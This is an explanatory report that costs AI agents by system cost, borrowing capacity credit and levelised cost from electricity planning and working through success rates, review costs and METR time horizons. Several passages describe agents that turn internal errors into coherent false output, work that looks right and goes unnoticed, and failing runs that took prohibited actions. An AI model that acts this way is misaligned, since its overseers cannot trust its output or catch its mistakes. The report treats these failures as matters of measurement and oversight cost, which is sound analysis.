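# Valuing unreliable AI agents by system cost rather than per-task price

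## How power economics compares reliable and unreliable supply

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as an email account or a company database, to carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. Its per-task price is what a firm pays for the computing it uses on one task. Agents usually look far cheaper than people when this price is compared with the wage for the same task, but the firm pays it whether or not the result is usable, and somebody still has to check the work, redo what fails and bear the cost of mistakes. Electricity planners faced a similar problem with wind and solar power, which became cheap per unit of output but do not always deliver. To deal with it, they used capacity credit, which measures how much dependable supply an unreliable source can replace, and system cost, which includes what the rest of the system spends to accommodate that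 source.

*AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents in production, estimates the cost of having a person do a task by multiplying the hourly wage by 1.3 to cover benefits, and then by the hours a qualified person would need. By this method, a hypothetical clerk earning $30 an hour would cost $6.50 for a ten-minute task. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which compares 24 models on 690 workplace tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $0.355 a task, about an eighteenth of the clerk's cost. Real prices for human work can be higher. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that human workers charged $24.79 a task on average, and that agents took 88% less time on the tasks both completed, though it adds that people may still have to verify the agents' work.

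The gap is smaller than it looks because the agent's mistakes also cost money. In the same WorkBench results, Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the tasks and took a harmful wrong action on 1.9%, such as sending an email to the wrong person. If each of those actions took an hour of the clerk's time to put right, at $39 with benefits, they would add an average of about $0.74 per task, twice the price of the computing. The hour is a guess, and the estimate excludes the cost of checking. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, drawing on the consultancy's own experience, puts tokens (the units of text by which providers charge for computing) at 20 to 25% of the variable cost of a customer-service agent in banking, and human oversight at 70 to 75%.

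### Three ways an agent can be unreliable

An agent is unavailable when nobody can run it, such as when the provider's service is down. It fails visibly when it runs but stops before finishing, reports an error or returns plainly unusable work. It can also return wrong work that looks right. These failures lead to different costs, so a single success rate is a poor guide to what a firm will spend on them.

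When an AI agent is unavailable, people must be able to take over its work. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a written plan for manual fallback is useful only if the firm staffs it, keeps those staff competent to work without the AI, and exercises it often enough. A visible failure delays the work and requires a second attempt, but at least someone knows to make one.

Wrong work that looks plausible is harder to deal with because nothing prompts a second attempt. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of conversations with AI, calls a failure invisible if the output was wrong and the user did not catch it or react, and may even have thanked the AI. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes 22 incidents from eight weeks of running one agent system, and coins the term "fail-plausible" for cases where the system turned an internal error into coherent,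 false output. In these cases the reader got an output and no detector fired, whereas an ordinary crash would have left the output missing.

Agents are much better at noticing explicit errors from their tools than believable wrong values. In the experiments in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a tool the agent relied on returned one or the other. Agents treated the explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and the wrong value in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms. The experiments tested how well agents notice faulty tools, and people might be better or worse at noticing faulty agents. Still, a wrong value that the agent misses can end up in the finished work.

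A firm also can't find out which tasks are safe by trying each one once. *CoworkerBench* (2026) gives agents everyday office work alongside simulated coworkers. The best agent solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. Success therefore varied between runs on 32 tasks, and on half of those a failing run did something the task prohibited. Other failures are consistent. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found coding agents that rebuilt nearly the same wrong fix on every run, and repeating the task reveals nothing in such cases.

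### Demand, capacity and levelised cost

Electricity demand varies through the day and the year. Storing electricity is expensive, so a grid operator has to match supply to demand continuously, even when demand is at its highest, or peak. Beth Garza, a former head of the market monitor for the Texas grid, says in R Street Institute's *Grid planners and experts on why markets keep choosing renewables* that average load is only about half of the peak. A grid with only enough plants for the average hour would fall far short in the busiest ones. Planners call the goal of having enough supply at all times resource adequacy. *Resource Inadequacy*, from the research institute Resources for the Future (RFF), distinguishes this from the minute-by-minute running of the grid.

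Planners state a plant's capacity in megawatts (MW), a unit for the rate of production. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the electricity a plant delivers by running at one megawatt for an hour. A plant's capacity factor is its actual output over a year divided by what it would produce running at full capacity all year.

Gas, coal and nuclear plants are dispatchable, meaning the operator can turn them on and off as demand and price require. Wind and solar plants are intermittent because their output depends on the weather. When output drops, the operator has to call on other plants. An intermittent plant can produce a reasonable amount of electricity over a year and still produce none when demand peaks.

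The standard measure for comparing plants is levelised cost. Moraski, Qvist and Spokas (2025), in *Beyond LCOE*, describe the calculation in words: sum a project's discounted costs and divide by its discounted expected output. In symbols,

Levelised cost = Σ [Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ] ÷ Σ [Eₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ]

where Cₜ is what the owner spends in year t on building, fuel and maintenance, Eₜ is the plant's output in that year in megawatt-hours, r is the discount rate, and both sums run over the plant's life. Discounting gives later years less weight, since a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in twenty years. The answer is the constant price per megawatt-hour at which the plant would just recover its costs.

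Utilities adopted levelised cost when they were regulated monopolies and needed a simple rule that a regulator would accept. It worked because they used it to choose among plants of one kind, the "base load" plants that run nearly all the time. If two plants produce in the same hours, their output is worth the same, so the cheaper one is the better buy. *Not All Electricity Is Equal*, an explainer from the World Resources Institute, still recommends levelised cost for that choice and for tracking the cost of a single technology over time.

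### Two plants with the same levelised cost

Problems arose when analysts applied levelised cost to wind and solar. The best-known objection comes from the economist Paul Joskow, who argued in *Comparing the Costs of Intermittent and Dispatchable Electricity Generating Technologies* (2010; draft revised February 2011) that levelised cost treats every megawatt-hour as the same product at one price, although wholesale prices vary enormously over a year. A plant's value therefore depends on when it produces, which levelised cost does not take into account.

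The argument rests on a worked example in which the year has 3,000 peak hours, when electricity sells for $90 per MWh, and 5,760 off-peak hours, when it sells for $40. An investor can add one megawatt of either of two types of plant, and this addition is too small to change those prices.

The dispatchable plant costs $300,000 a year to own and $20 per MWh to run. It is available for 90% of the year, or 7,884 hours, and its owner schedules all maintenance off-peak, so it runs in every peak hour. The ownership cost is the same every year, so the levelised cost can be calculated from a single year as $300,000 ÷ 7,884 + $20, or $58.1 per MWh. The intermittent plant costs $150,000 a year to own and nothing to run. With a capacity factor of 30%, it produces 2,628 MWh a year at a levelised cost of $150,000 ÷ 2,628, or $57.1 per MWh. On this measure, the intermittent plant is slightly cheaper.

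Joskow then calculated what each plant would earn, using three output patterns for the intermittent one. The last column below shows revenue per unit of output.

| Plant | Peak MWh | Off-peak MWh | Revenue | Cost | Profit | Revenue per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchable | 3,000 | 4,884 | $465,360 | $457,680 | $7,680 | $59.0 |
| Intermittent, off-peak only | 0 | 2,628 | $105,120 | $150,000 | −$44,880 | $40.0 |
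| Intermittent, some peak output | 500 | 2,128 | $130,120 | $150,000 | −$19,880 | $49.5 |
| Intermittent, peak only | 2,628 | 0 | $236,520 | $150,000 | $86,520 | $90.0 |

The intermittent plant's levelised cost is $57.1 in all three of its rows, yet its result runs from a heavy loss to a profit eleven times that of the dispatchable plant. The off-peak case is extreme, though Joskow considers it not far from the record of wind in California, and the middle case has roughly the peak-hour output of wind farms in New York State. The peak-only case is closer to solar. So the objection is to the measure, which can undervalue an intermittent plant as well as overvalue it. (The paper's remark that the dispatchable plant's output is worth over four times as much compares yearly revenue per megawatt of capacity in the off-peak case. Per megawatt-hour the gap is $59 against $40.)

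Two physically identical megawatt-hours can be different products, because a customer who needs power at six in the evening cannot use power that a wind farm produced at three in the morning unless somebody paid to store it. In Joskow's illustration, wind power at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour costs more than it is worth if it arrives mainly at night, when power is worth 2.5 cents. A gas turbine at 25 cents can still be economical if it runs reliably whenever the price is higher than that. WRI adds that power is worth more when it is produced close to customers, and when its output is easy to predict, since predictability helps the operator keep supply and demand in balance.

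Joskow proposed judging each plant by the market value of the power it would produce, compared with its full lifetime cost. The example deliberately leaves out what the grid spends to absorb an intermittent plant's swings in output, which studies of the time mostly put below $10 per MWh, usually without counting new transmission lines or the upkeep of conventional plants. It also deliberately holds prices fixed, which is reasonable when adding one megawatt but not ten thousand. Large numbers of intermittent plants change the economics of the rest of the grid. For example, MIT (2021) notes that dispatchable plants run for fewer hours, so each unit they produce costs more. Ontario's government approved small nuclear reactors with a higher levelised cost than the alternatives because, as Moraski and colleagues recount, the grid operator's analysis found them cost-effective compared with the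 equivalent wind, solar, storage and transmission.

### From megawatt-hours to finished tasks

*Introducing LCOAI* (Curcio, 2025) proposed a levelised cost of artificial intelligence, which *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) defines as capital cost plus discounted running costs, divided by the number of valid outputs. This improves on a bare per-task price because it includes the cost of unusable outputs without counting them as output. Joskow's objection still applies, however, because the metric counts every valid output equally, regardless of its value.

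For agents, the value of work varies more from task to task than from hour to hour. Suppose a support desk receives 80 routine requests, which take staff 5 minutes each, and 20 hard ones, which take 40 minutes each, for a total of 1,200 minutes. One agent resolves 72 routine requests and no hard ones. Another resolves 54 routine requests and 18 hard ones. Both succeed on 72% of requests at the same price. Before subtracting any time spent checking their work, the first agent saves 360 minutes, or 30% of the total, and the second saves 990 minutes, or 82.5%. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's success rate is not the percentage of human labour it removes, because a small number of exceptions can take up a large share of the hours.

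Measurements show the same thing for checking. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a rule sent the less confident verdicts to human review. On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time, so a ranking by accuracy would put them nearly level. To qualify at 76% reliability, however, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand cases. The review figures assume that reviewers resolve 90% of the cases they receive.

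With that in hand, the vocabulary of power systems translates fairly directly, with some slack in each row.

| Power system | Work done by agents | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant | Agent fleet: all the agents a firm runs on one kind of work | Megawatt-hours are physically alike; tasks are not |
| Peak demand | The busiest period for that work | Some work can wait in a queue at little cost |
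| Outage | Agents unavailable or failing | A plant that is down produces nothing; a failing agent can do harm |
| Reserve plant | Fallback staff: people kept able and available to take over | People lose skills they do not practise |
| Unserved demand | Work left undone or delivered wrong | Customers notice a power cut at once; nobody may notice a wrong answer |

The last row matters most. When a grid falls short, the operator can count the megawatt-hours that customers did not get, but when an agent returns plausible wrong work, the firm's records show a completed task. An escaped error is one that no check catches before somebody uses the work. A firm can only estimate how many it has, for example by having people re-examine a random sample, and a firm that relies on complaints will overestimate how dependable its agents are. This also weakens any service standard, the stated limit on how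 often work may be left undone or delivered wrong, because the firm can verify from its own logs how often work was left undone but needs deliberate and costly checking to find out how often it was wrong.

Work that can wait in a queue, however, needs less reserve capacity than a power grid does. If an agent fails to process an invoice on Monday, the invoice can often wait until Tuesday. The queue acts as a kind of storage, which is expensive for power grids. Urgent work such as emergency dispatch needs about as much reserve capacity as a grid.

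### Existing calculations for agents

Applying capacity credit and system cost to AI agents is a proposal. Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no study that calculates either for a fleet of agents, though most of the parts needed exist separately. *Assured autonomy* (2025) comes closest to the comparison with the grid. It argues that monitoring and fallback should be part of the design of AI systems, as they are in power systems, but does not calculate the total cost.

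Research on oversight, including the work of Chatrath and colleagues, has taken the calculations further. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) derives an agent workflow's reliability and its expected oversight cost from a single rule for when to bring in a person, so a firm that chooses one also sets the other. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adds a risk adjustment to the cost of training and running an AI worker. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) concludes that evaluators need to separate the cost of executing a task, the value of the work, and the return left after paying for human oversight.

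*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models staffing for an AI whose reliability drifts between better and worse states. Each state leaves a minimum amount of work that people must handle. If the average of those amounts, weighted by how long each state lasts, exceeds what the staff can process, the backlog grows without limit. A grid planner would want more than this minimum capacity, because planners size a grid for its worst hours, and a team that copes on average can still fall far behind during a bad spell. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the shortage of human checkers will worsen, since firms can expand agent labour by buying computing while oversight still depends on a limited supply of people.

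Herbold (2026) comes closest to a full calculation of system cost in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*. He simulated two years of development by mixed teams of people and agents, and searched for the cheapest team that could deliver at least 98% of the required features, counting developers' pay, tokens and the cost of bugs that reach users. Teams with agents were cheaper in 71.6% of the scenarios where an all-human team could keep up. The share was 98.8% with the most capable agents and 55.6% with the least capable.

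In the model, token price was a poor guide to total cost. Computing for one feature cost $2.28 with the least capable agents and $7.60 with the most capable, but teams using the cheaper agents had total costs per feature 7.6 times as high, largely because more bugs escaped. Many of the model's inputs come from benchmarks or are assumptions, such as two and a half hours a week to monitor each supervised agent, and Herbold says the next step is to check the model against real projects. The model's three costs do not include keeping people ready in case the agents stop working.

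## What the price per task counts and what it leaves out

The crudest measure of an agent's cost is the price per token. Firms and researchers also calculate the price per attempt, the price per success, and the cost per output over a system's whole life. Each measure includes more of a firm's spending than the one before, but as usually calculated, none includes the time people take to check the work.

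### From tokens to attempts

A provider charges one rate for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher rate for the tokens it writes (output). To estimate its costs, *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) used the peak rates in September 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. These were $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens, which gives

Price per attempt = (1.32 × input tokens + 3.96 × output tokens) ÷ 1,000,000

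An agent that reads 600,000 tokens and writes 40,000 would therefore cost $0.95 per attempt. The estimate leaves out discounts for off-peak use and repeated input, so a real bill could be lower. It also leaves out the charges for GPT-5.5, which judged the results.

The price per token is a poor guide to the price per attempt because models use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a synthetic biobank for training and testing AI research agents, reports the total cost of 60 attempts by each of several models. The averages below come from those totals.

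| Model | Tokens per attempt | Average price per million tokens | Price per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 690,000 | $5.99 | $4.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 456,000 | $4.43 | $2.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 381,000 | $3.85 | $1.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 185,000 | $1.38 | $0.26 |

Opus 5 cost about four times as much as Haiku 4.5 per token but sixteen times as much per attempt. A firm that runs open models on its own hardware pays for the machines instead of paying per token. *DrugTargetWorld* imputes a price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, which puts the cost of its self-hosted models between 5 and 22 cents an attempt.

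### The price of a success

To account for failed attempts, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed dividing the cost of an attempt by the probability that it succeeds:

Cost-of-pass = C ÷ R

where C is the expected cost of one attempt at a problem, including any charges for outside tools, and R is the probability of a correct answer. The reasoning is that a firm keeps trying until it gets a success. If attempts are independent, it needs 1/R of them on average. An agent that costs $0.95 an attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of $1.90, and one that never succeeds has an infinite cost-of-pass.

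Erol and colleagues count a human expert as another way to get the answer and assume the expert is almost always right, so the expert's cost-of-pass is just the cost of their time. For each problem, they take the cheapest option. With the models of 2024 and early 2025, paying more per token was often worthwhile on hard problems. On a set of competition mathematics problems, with an expert available in both cases, the expected cost was $15.33 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini. Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer rarely improved results enough to justify the extra cost.

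The choice of human baseline also matters, since experts now use AI themselves. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, ran the open model GLM 5.2 on the 220 professional tasks of the GDPval benchmark. Measured against experts working alone, the model produced work worth $74.19 per task on average, at a cost of about $1.92. The net value of its output fell by 70% when the baseline was experts who had used AI, who were faster and produced work that was harder to match.

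Cost-of-pass also depends on attempts being independent, and Erol and colleagues define it for one problem at a time. A firm usually knows only its agent's average success rate over many tasks, and dividing the price of an attempt by that average underestimates the cost per success. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on four tasks in ten and a 10% chance on the other six. Its average success rate of 38% suggests 2.6 attempts per success. But the easy tasks need 1.25 attempts each on average and the hard ones need 10, so the true average is 6.5.

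Real agents show this pattern. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has run many agents repeatedly on the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis in which 83% of those sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The CoworkerBench results are consistent with this. If the best agent had had its overall 68.2% chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 97% of tasks at least once in three runs, but it solved 84%. On the remaining 16%, the second and third attempts added cost without producing a success.

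### Spreading the cost over a system's life

Cost-of-pass leaves out what a firm spends before the first attempt, such as connecting the agent to its databases. Curcio's levelised cost of AI includes it:

Levelised cost of AI = (K + Σ Oₜ) ÷ Σ Vₜ

Here K is the upfront cost, Oₜ is the running cost in year t, and Vₜ is the number of valid outputs in that year. Curcio discounts future costs only when the calculation covers more than about two years.

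In Curcio's first example, a firm spends $50,000 to integrate OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and $0.01 on each of 10 million outputs in a year, for a total of $150,000, or $15.00 per thousand outputs. Claude Haiku has the same upfront cost but costs $0.0048 per output, which brings the total to $9.80 per thousand. A self-hosted Llama model also costs $0.0048 per output but $200,000 upfront, which brings the total to $24.80 per thousand. Curcio estimates that self-hosting becomes worthwhile at roughly 30 to 40 million outputs a year. On these inputs, it becomes cheaper than GPT-4.1 at about 29 million outputs, but never cheaper than Haiku, because the cost per output is the same and the upfront cost is four times as high.

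Curcio's count of "valid" outputs excludes health checks, background processes and internal administrative queries, but it includes wrong answers. A chatbot's reply counts as valid even if it confidently misinforms a customer.

*DICOMPUTE* (2026), a framework for running AI on many scattered computers, uses a stricter denominator. It divides all costs, including those of failure, by N × a × p, where N is the number of requests, a is the share the system accepts, and p is the probability that an accepted request finishes correctly and on time. If the GPT-4.1 system accepted every request and got 80% of them right, its cost would rise from $15.00 to $18.75 per thousand, excluding any damage done by the two million wrong answers.

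### Knowing which attempts succeeded

Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate assumes that the firm can tell successes from failures, so that it knows when to stop and when to retry. Neither cost-of-pass nor the levelised cost of AI includes the cost of checking. Leaving it out is reasonable for a benchmark with an answer key, and nearly so for some programming, where automated tests catch most failures at little cost. But if the agent drafts letters to customers, someone has to read them to find the failures.

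If checking an attempt costs k and never goes wrong, the formula becomes

Cost per success = (C + k) ÷ R

The agent that costs $0.95 an attempt succeeds half the time, so its cost-of-pass is $1.90. If the clerk from the earlier example spends ten minutes checking each attempt, at a cost of $6.50, the firm pays $7.45 each time, whether the attempt succeeds or fails. The cost per success is then $7.45 ÷ 0.5, or $14.90, nearly eight times the cost-of-pass.

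Now suppose the clerk misses one wrong result in five. Out of every 100 attempts, the clerk accepts the 50 that are right and 10 that are wrong, so the cost per accepted result is $7.45 ÷ 0.6, or $12.42. This cost is lower because the checking is worse, and one accepted result in six is now wrong. A firm that accepted everything would pay even less, $0.95 per task, but half of its finished work would be wrong. Any unit cost that counts accepted work as successful therefore falls when checking is careless.

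The figures from Zeinali and colleagues have the same gap. They value an output at the full worth of the expert's time if it beats or ties with the expert's own version, and at nothing if it loses. An AI judge decided the result, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 outputs they compared. The judge was also given the expert's finished version, and a firm that already had one would not need the agent's.

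### How failure grows with task length

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert, and summarises an agent by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model explained METR's early data. The agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, perhaps because a long task is a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole. If t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon,

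Chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

and the expected number of attempts is 2^(t/h). Success halves with every additional h, in the same way that a radioactive material decays. An agent with a 5-hour horizon would complete a quarter of 10-hour tasks and a sixteenth of 20-hour ones.

Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate can change as the task goes on:

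Chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls during the task, so an agent that has completed the early part is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every AI model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the correction and put k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. The table compares k = 1 with k = 0.7 for an agent with a 5-hour horizon.

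| Task length | Success, constant rate | Attempts needed | Success, falling rate | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | 1.1 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 4 hours | 57% | 1.7 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 8 hours | 33% | 3.0 | 38% | 2.6 |
| 24 hours | 3.6% | 28 | 13% | 8.0 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | 256 | 5.1% | 20 |

The falling failure rate predicts more success on long tasks and less on short ones than a constant rate does. METR's first results fit the falling rate better. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A constant rate implies a gap of 3.1 times, and a falling rate with k = 0.7 implies about five.

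The difference is largest for work that has to be nearly always right. At 99% reliability, an agent with a 5-hour horizon could handle tasks of about four minutes if the rate were constant, but only 43 seconds if k = 0.7. METR uses a third curve, described in its note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). According to Ord, this curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's but predicts a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

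Zhao doubts that the failure rate falls within a task. If some tasks have a high constant failure rate and others a low one, both kinds contribute successes among short tasks, but nearly all the successes among long tasks come from the low-rate kind. The combined curve then flattens as if agents became more reliable with time. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant rate but differed in difficulty, a Weibull fit gave k = 0.53. The fitted k is therefore only a minimum for k within a task, and the same curve could appear even if the failure rate within each task were rising.

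The table's attempt counts are correct only if all tasks of a given length are equally hard, so that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. If difficulty varies, a failed attempt is a sign of a hard task, and the table underestimates both the number of attempts needed and the bill. The unanimous runs in METR's data suggest that difficulty varies a lot.

Zhao also tested whether the same steps get harder inside a longer task. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, carried out a chain of arithmetic steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had only 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 when it had 48. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the difference. The task is artificial, but the result is a reason to give agents work in smaller pieces.

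### What an eight-hour task costs

*Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combined Ord's model with the price of computing. After a comment from Ord, Stakenborg reran it with Hamilton's falling rate and added the cost of review. In her model, an agent takes 80 steps for each hour of human work, at $0.22 a step, and a person costs $150 an hour. The agent's horizon is 5 hours and k is 0.7.

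For an 8-hour task, one attempt takes 640 steps and costs $140.80. At 2.62 attempts per success, computing costs $369 per success, compared with $1,200 for a person to do the task. If a person also reviews every attempt, and review takes 20% of the time the task would take, each attempt needs 1.6 hours of review, which costs $240. Review adds $629 per success, raising the agent's total to $998 and reducing the saving from 69% to 17%. Both the 20% figure and a reviewer who makes no mistakes are assumptions.

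A 5-hour time horizon was already out of date when Cotra (2026) published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure is 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. If that pace held from March to November, the best horizon would now be about 48 hours, though this is an extrapolation.

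The table recalculates the 8-hour task with everything except the horizon unchanged.

| 50% horizon | Success per attempt | Computing | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 38% | $369 | $629 | $998 |
| 12 hours | 59% | $237 | $404 | $642 |
| 48 hours (extrapolated) | 82% | $172 | $292 | $464 |

Longer horizons reduce both costs, because the firm pays for fewer failed attempts and reviews fewer of them. The total falls from $960 at the low end of Cotra's interval to $446 at the high end. The agent is cheaper than the person throughout, but the size of the saving depends on a horizon that METR can estimate only very roughly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time hardly changed.

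A person's cost grows in proportion to the length of the task, but an agent's grows faster because each attempt costs more and a larger share of attempts fail. A 40-hour task costs $6,000 if a person does it. Including review, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would cost $9,526, and one with a 48-hour horizon would cost $3,505.

The obvious remedy is to split up the work. For an agent with a 5-hour horizon, a single 24-hour task would cost $9,128 with review, compared with $3,600 for the person. Split into twelve 2-hour pieces, with someone reviewing each piece and the agent retrying only the failures, the same task would cost $1,646. This works only if the pieces are separable and a reviewer can judge each one by itself, and the $1,646 leaves out the effort of dividing the job and recombining the results. The gain may also shrink for very short pieces. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation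 and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks.

The model is weakest in how it treats repeated attempts. If the 38% success rate came from the mixture described earlier, with easy tasks at 80% and hard ones at 10%, the firm would need 6.5 attempts per success and pay $2,475, about twice the cost of the person. A sensible firm would stop sooner. It could allow one attempt and then give failures to a person, which costs $140.80 + $240 + 0.618 × $1,200, or $1,123. This figure holds whether or not attempts are independent, but it is only 6% less than having a person do every task. With a 12-hour horizon, the same policy costs $869 and saves 28%.

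These horizons also come mainly from software tasks that a computer can score. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update added tasks that require judgement, such as designing new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Agents are likely to succeed less often at such work, and reviewing it is likely to cost more.

### Cheaper computing

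In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen faster. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. The five benchmarks behind the 47% estimate cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the rate for office work could be different.

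Stakenborg's price for computing probably needs a large cut. The GLM 5.2 runs cost $1.92 per task and saved 1.64 hours of expert time on average, or about $1.17 for each hour saved. In her model, computing costs $46 for each hour of successfully completed work. The tasks and AI models differ, but $46 still looks out of date.

If computing cost a thirteenth as much and the horizon were still 5 hours, the computing cost of the 8-hour task would fall from $369 to $28. Review would still cost $629, so the total would fall from $998 to $657, or by 34%. Another 13-fold fall would take the total to $631, a further saving of only 4%. Extending the horizon from 5 to 12 hours at the old price would lower the total slightly more than the first 13-fold fall, because it would reduce the number of reviews. A firm can't count on getting both the lower price and the longer horizon at once, because the 13-fold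 figure is for a fixed level of performance, and a firm that always buys the newest model pays that model's price.

If H is the cost of having a person do the task and f is the share of the task's time that one review takes, the agent is cheaper when (C + f × H) ÷ R is less than H. Rearranging gives

f < R − C ÷ H

If computing is free, C is zero, and the agent is cheaper only if the time to review an attempt, as a share of the time a person needs for the task, is less than the agent's success rate. For the 8-hour task and a 5-hour horizon, the limit is 38%, so if a careful review takes more than about three hours, the person is cheaper at any price of computing.

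## The cost of checking an agent's work

Stakenborg assumed that a review takes 20% of the time the task would take, but OpenAI has measured it using *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), a benchmark of tasks taken from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Doing a task took a professional 404 minutes on average, which costs $361 at median wages. Experts who graded AI models' work on 220 of the tasks took an average of 109 minutes, or $86, per grading. A review therefore costs 24% as much as doing the task.

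### OpenAI's cost comparison

An appendix to the paper first divides the cost of the person by the price of the computing. For GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, the person cost 474 times as much, which puts the computing at about $0.76 a task. The appendix then adds review and rework. In one approach, an expert runs the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

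Cost with one try = C + k + (1 − R) × H

As before, C is the price of an attempt, k the cost of checking it, H the cost of having a person do the task, and R the chance of success. For R, Patwardhan and colleagues use the model's win rate, which is how often expert graders preferred its work to a human expert's without knowing which was which. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, so a task costs C + k + (1 − R)H = $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or $307. Having a person do the task now costs only 1.18 times as much.

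The expert can also try several times before taking over:

Cost with n tries = (C + k) × [1 − (1 − R)ⁿ] ÷ R + (1 − R)ⁿ × H

The first part of the formula covers computing and review on each try, and the second covers doing by hand whatever still fails. For GPT-5, the total is $274 with up to two tries and $254 with up to three. With no limit, the formula becomes (C + k) ÷ R, the cost per success from the previous section, which is $222. The person costs 1.63 times as much. Like cost-of-pass, this calculation is too optimistic if some tasks are much harder than others.

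### How good the agent has to be

As in the previous section, the agent is cheaper when R is greater than (C + k) ÷ H. With GPT-5's costs, this threshold is $86.76 ÷ $361, or about 24%. The same condition applies to each further try, so retrying can't make an agent below the threshold cheaper. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, made the work more expensive with one try and even more expensive with many.

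If an expert reviews every output at $86, even a perfect agent with free computing can make the work at most 4.2 times cheaper ($361 ÷ $86). The table shows the person's cost divided by the cost of using the agent at various success rates. The GPT-4o and GPT-5 rows come from the paper, and the others leave out the price of computing.

| Agent | Success rate | One try, then a person | Unlimited tries |
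|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.18 | 1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, ties included | 47.6% | 1.31 | 2.00 |
| Hypothetical | 80% | 2.28 | 3.36 |
| Hypothetical | 100% | 4.20 | 4.20 |

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the paper. Its 47.6% success rate includes ties with the human expert, whereas the paper's formulas define a win as being rated better. A firm would presumably be happy with a tie. Today's models should do better, but the newer rankings don't fit the formulas because they don't give a success rate against people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* runs current models on the same tasks and rates them against one another. Its top model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a rating of 1866.

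Some of the simplifications in OpenAI's calculation make agents look worse than they are. The calculation includes no review of the person's work, although Patwardhan and colleagues note that such reviews are common. If the person's work also needed an $86 review, it would cost $447, and a perfect agent would make the work 5.2 times cheaper. Experts also get better at instructing the model after a failed try, and quicker at reviewing its work. The 109-minute review time may also be too high, since graders had to rank two or more versions of each task.

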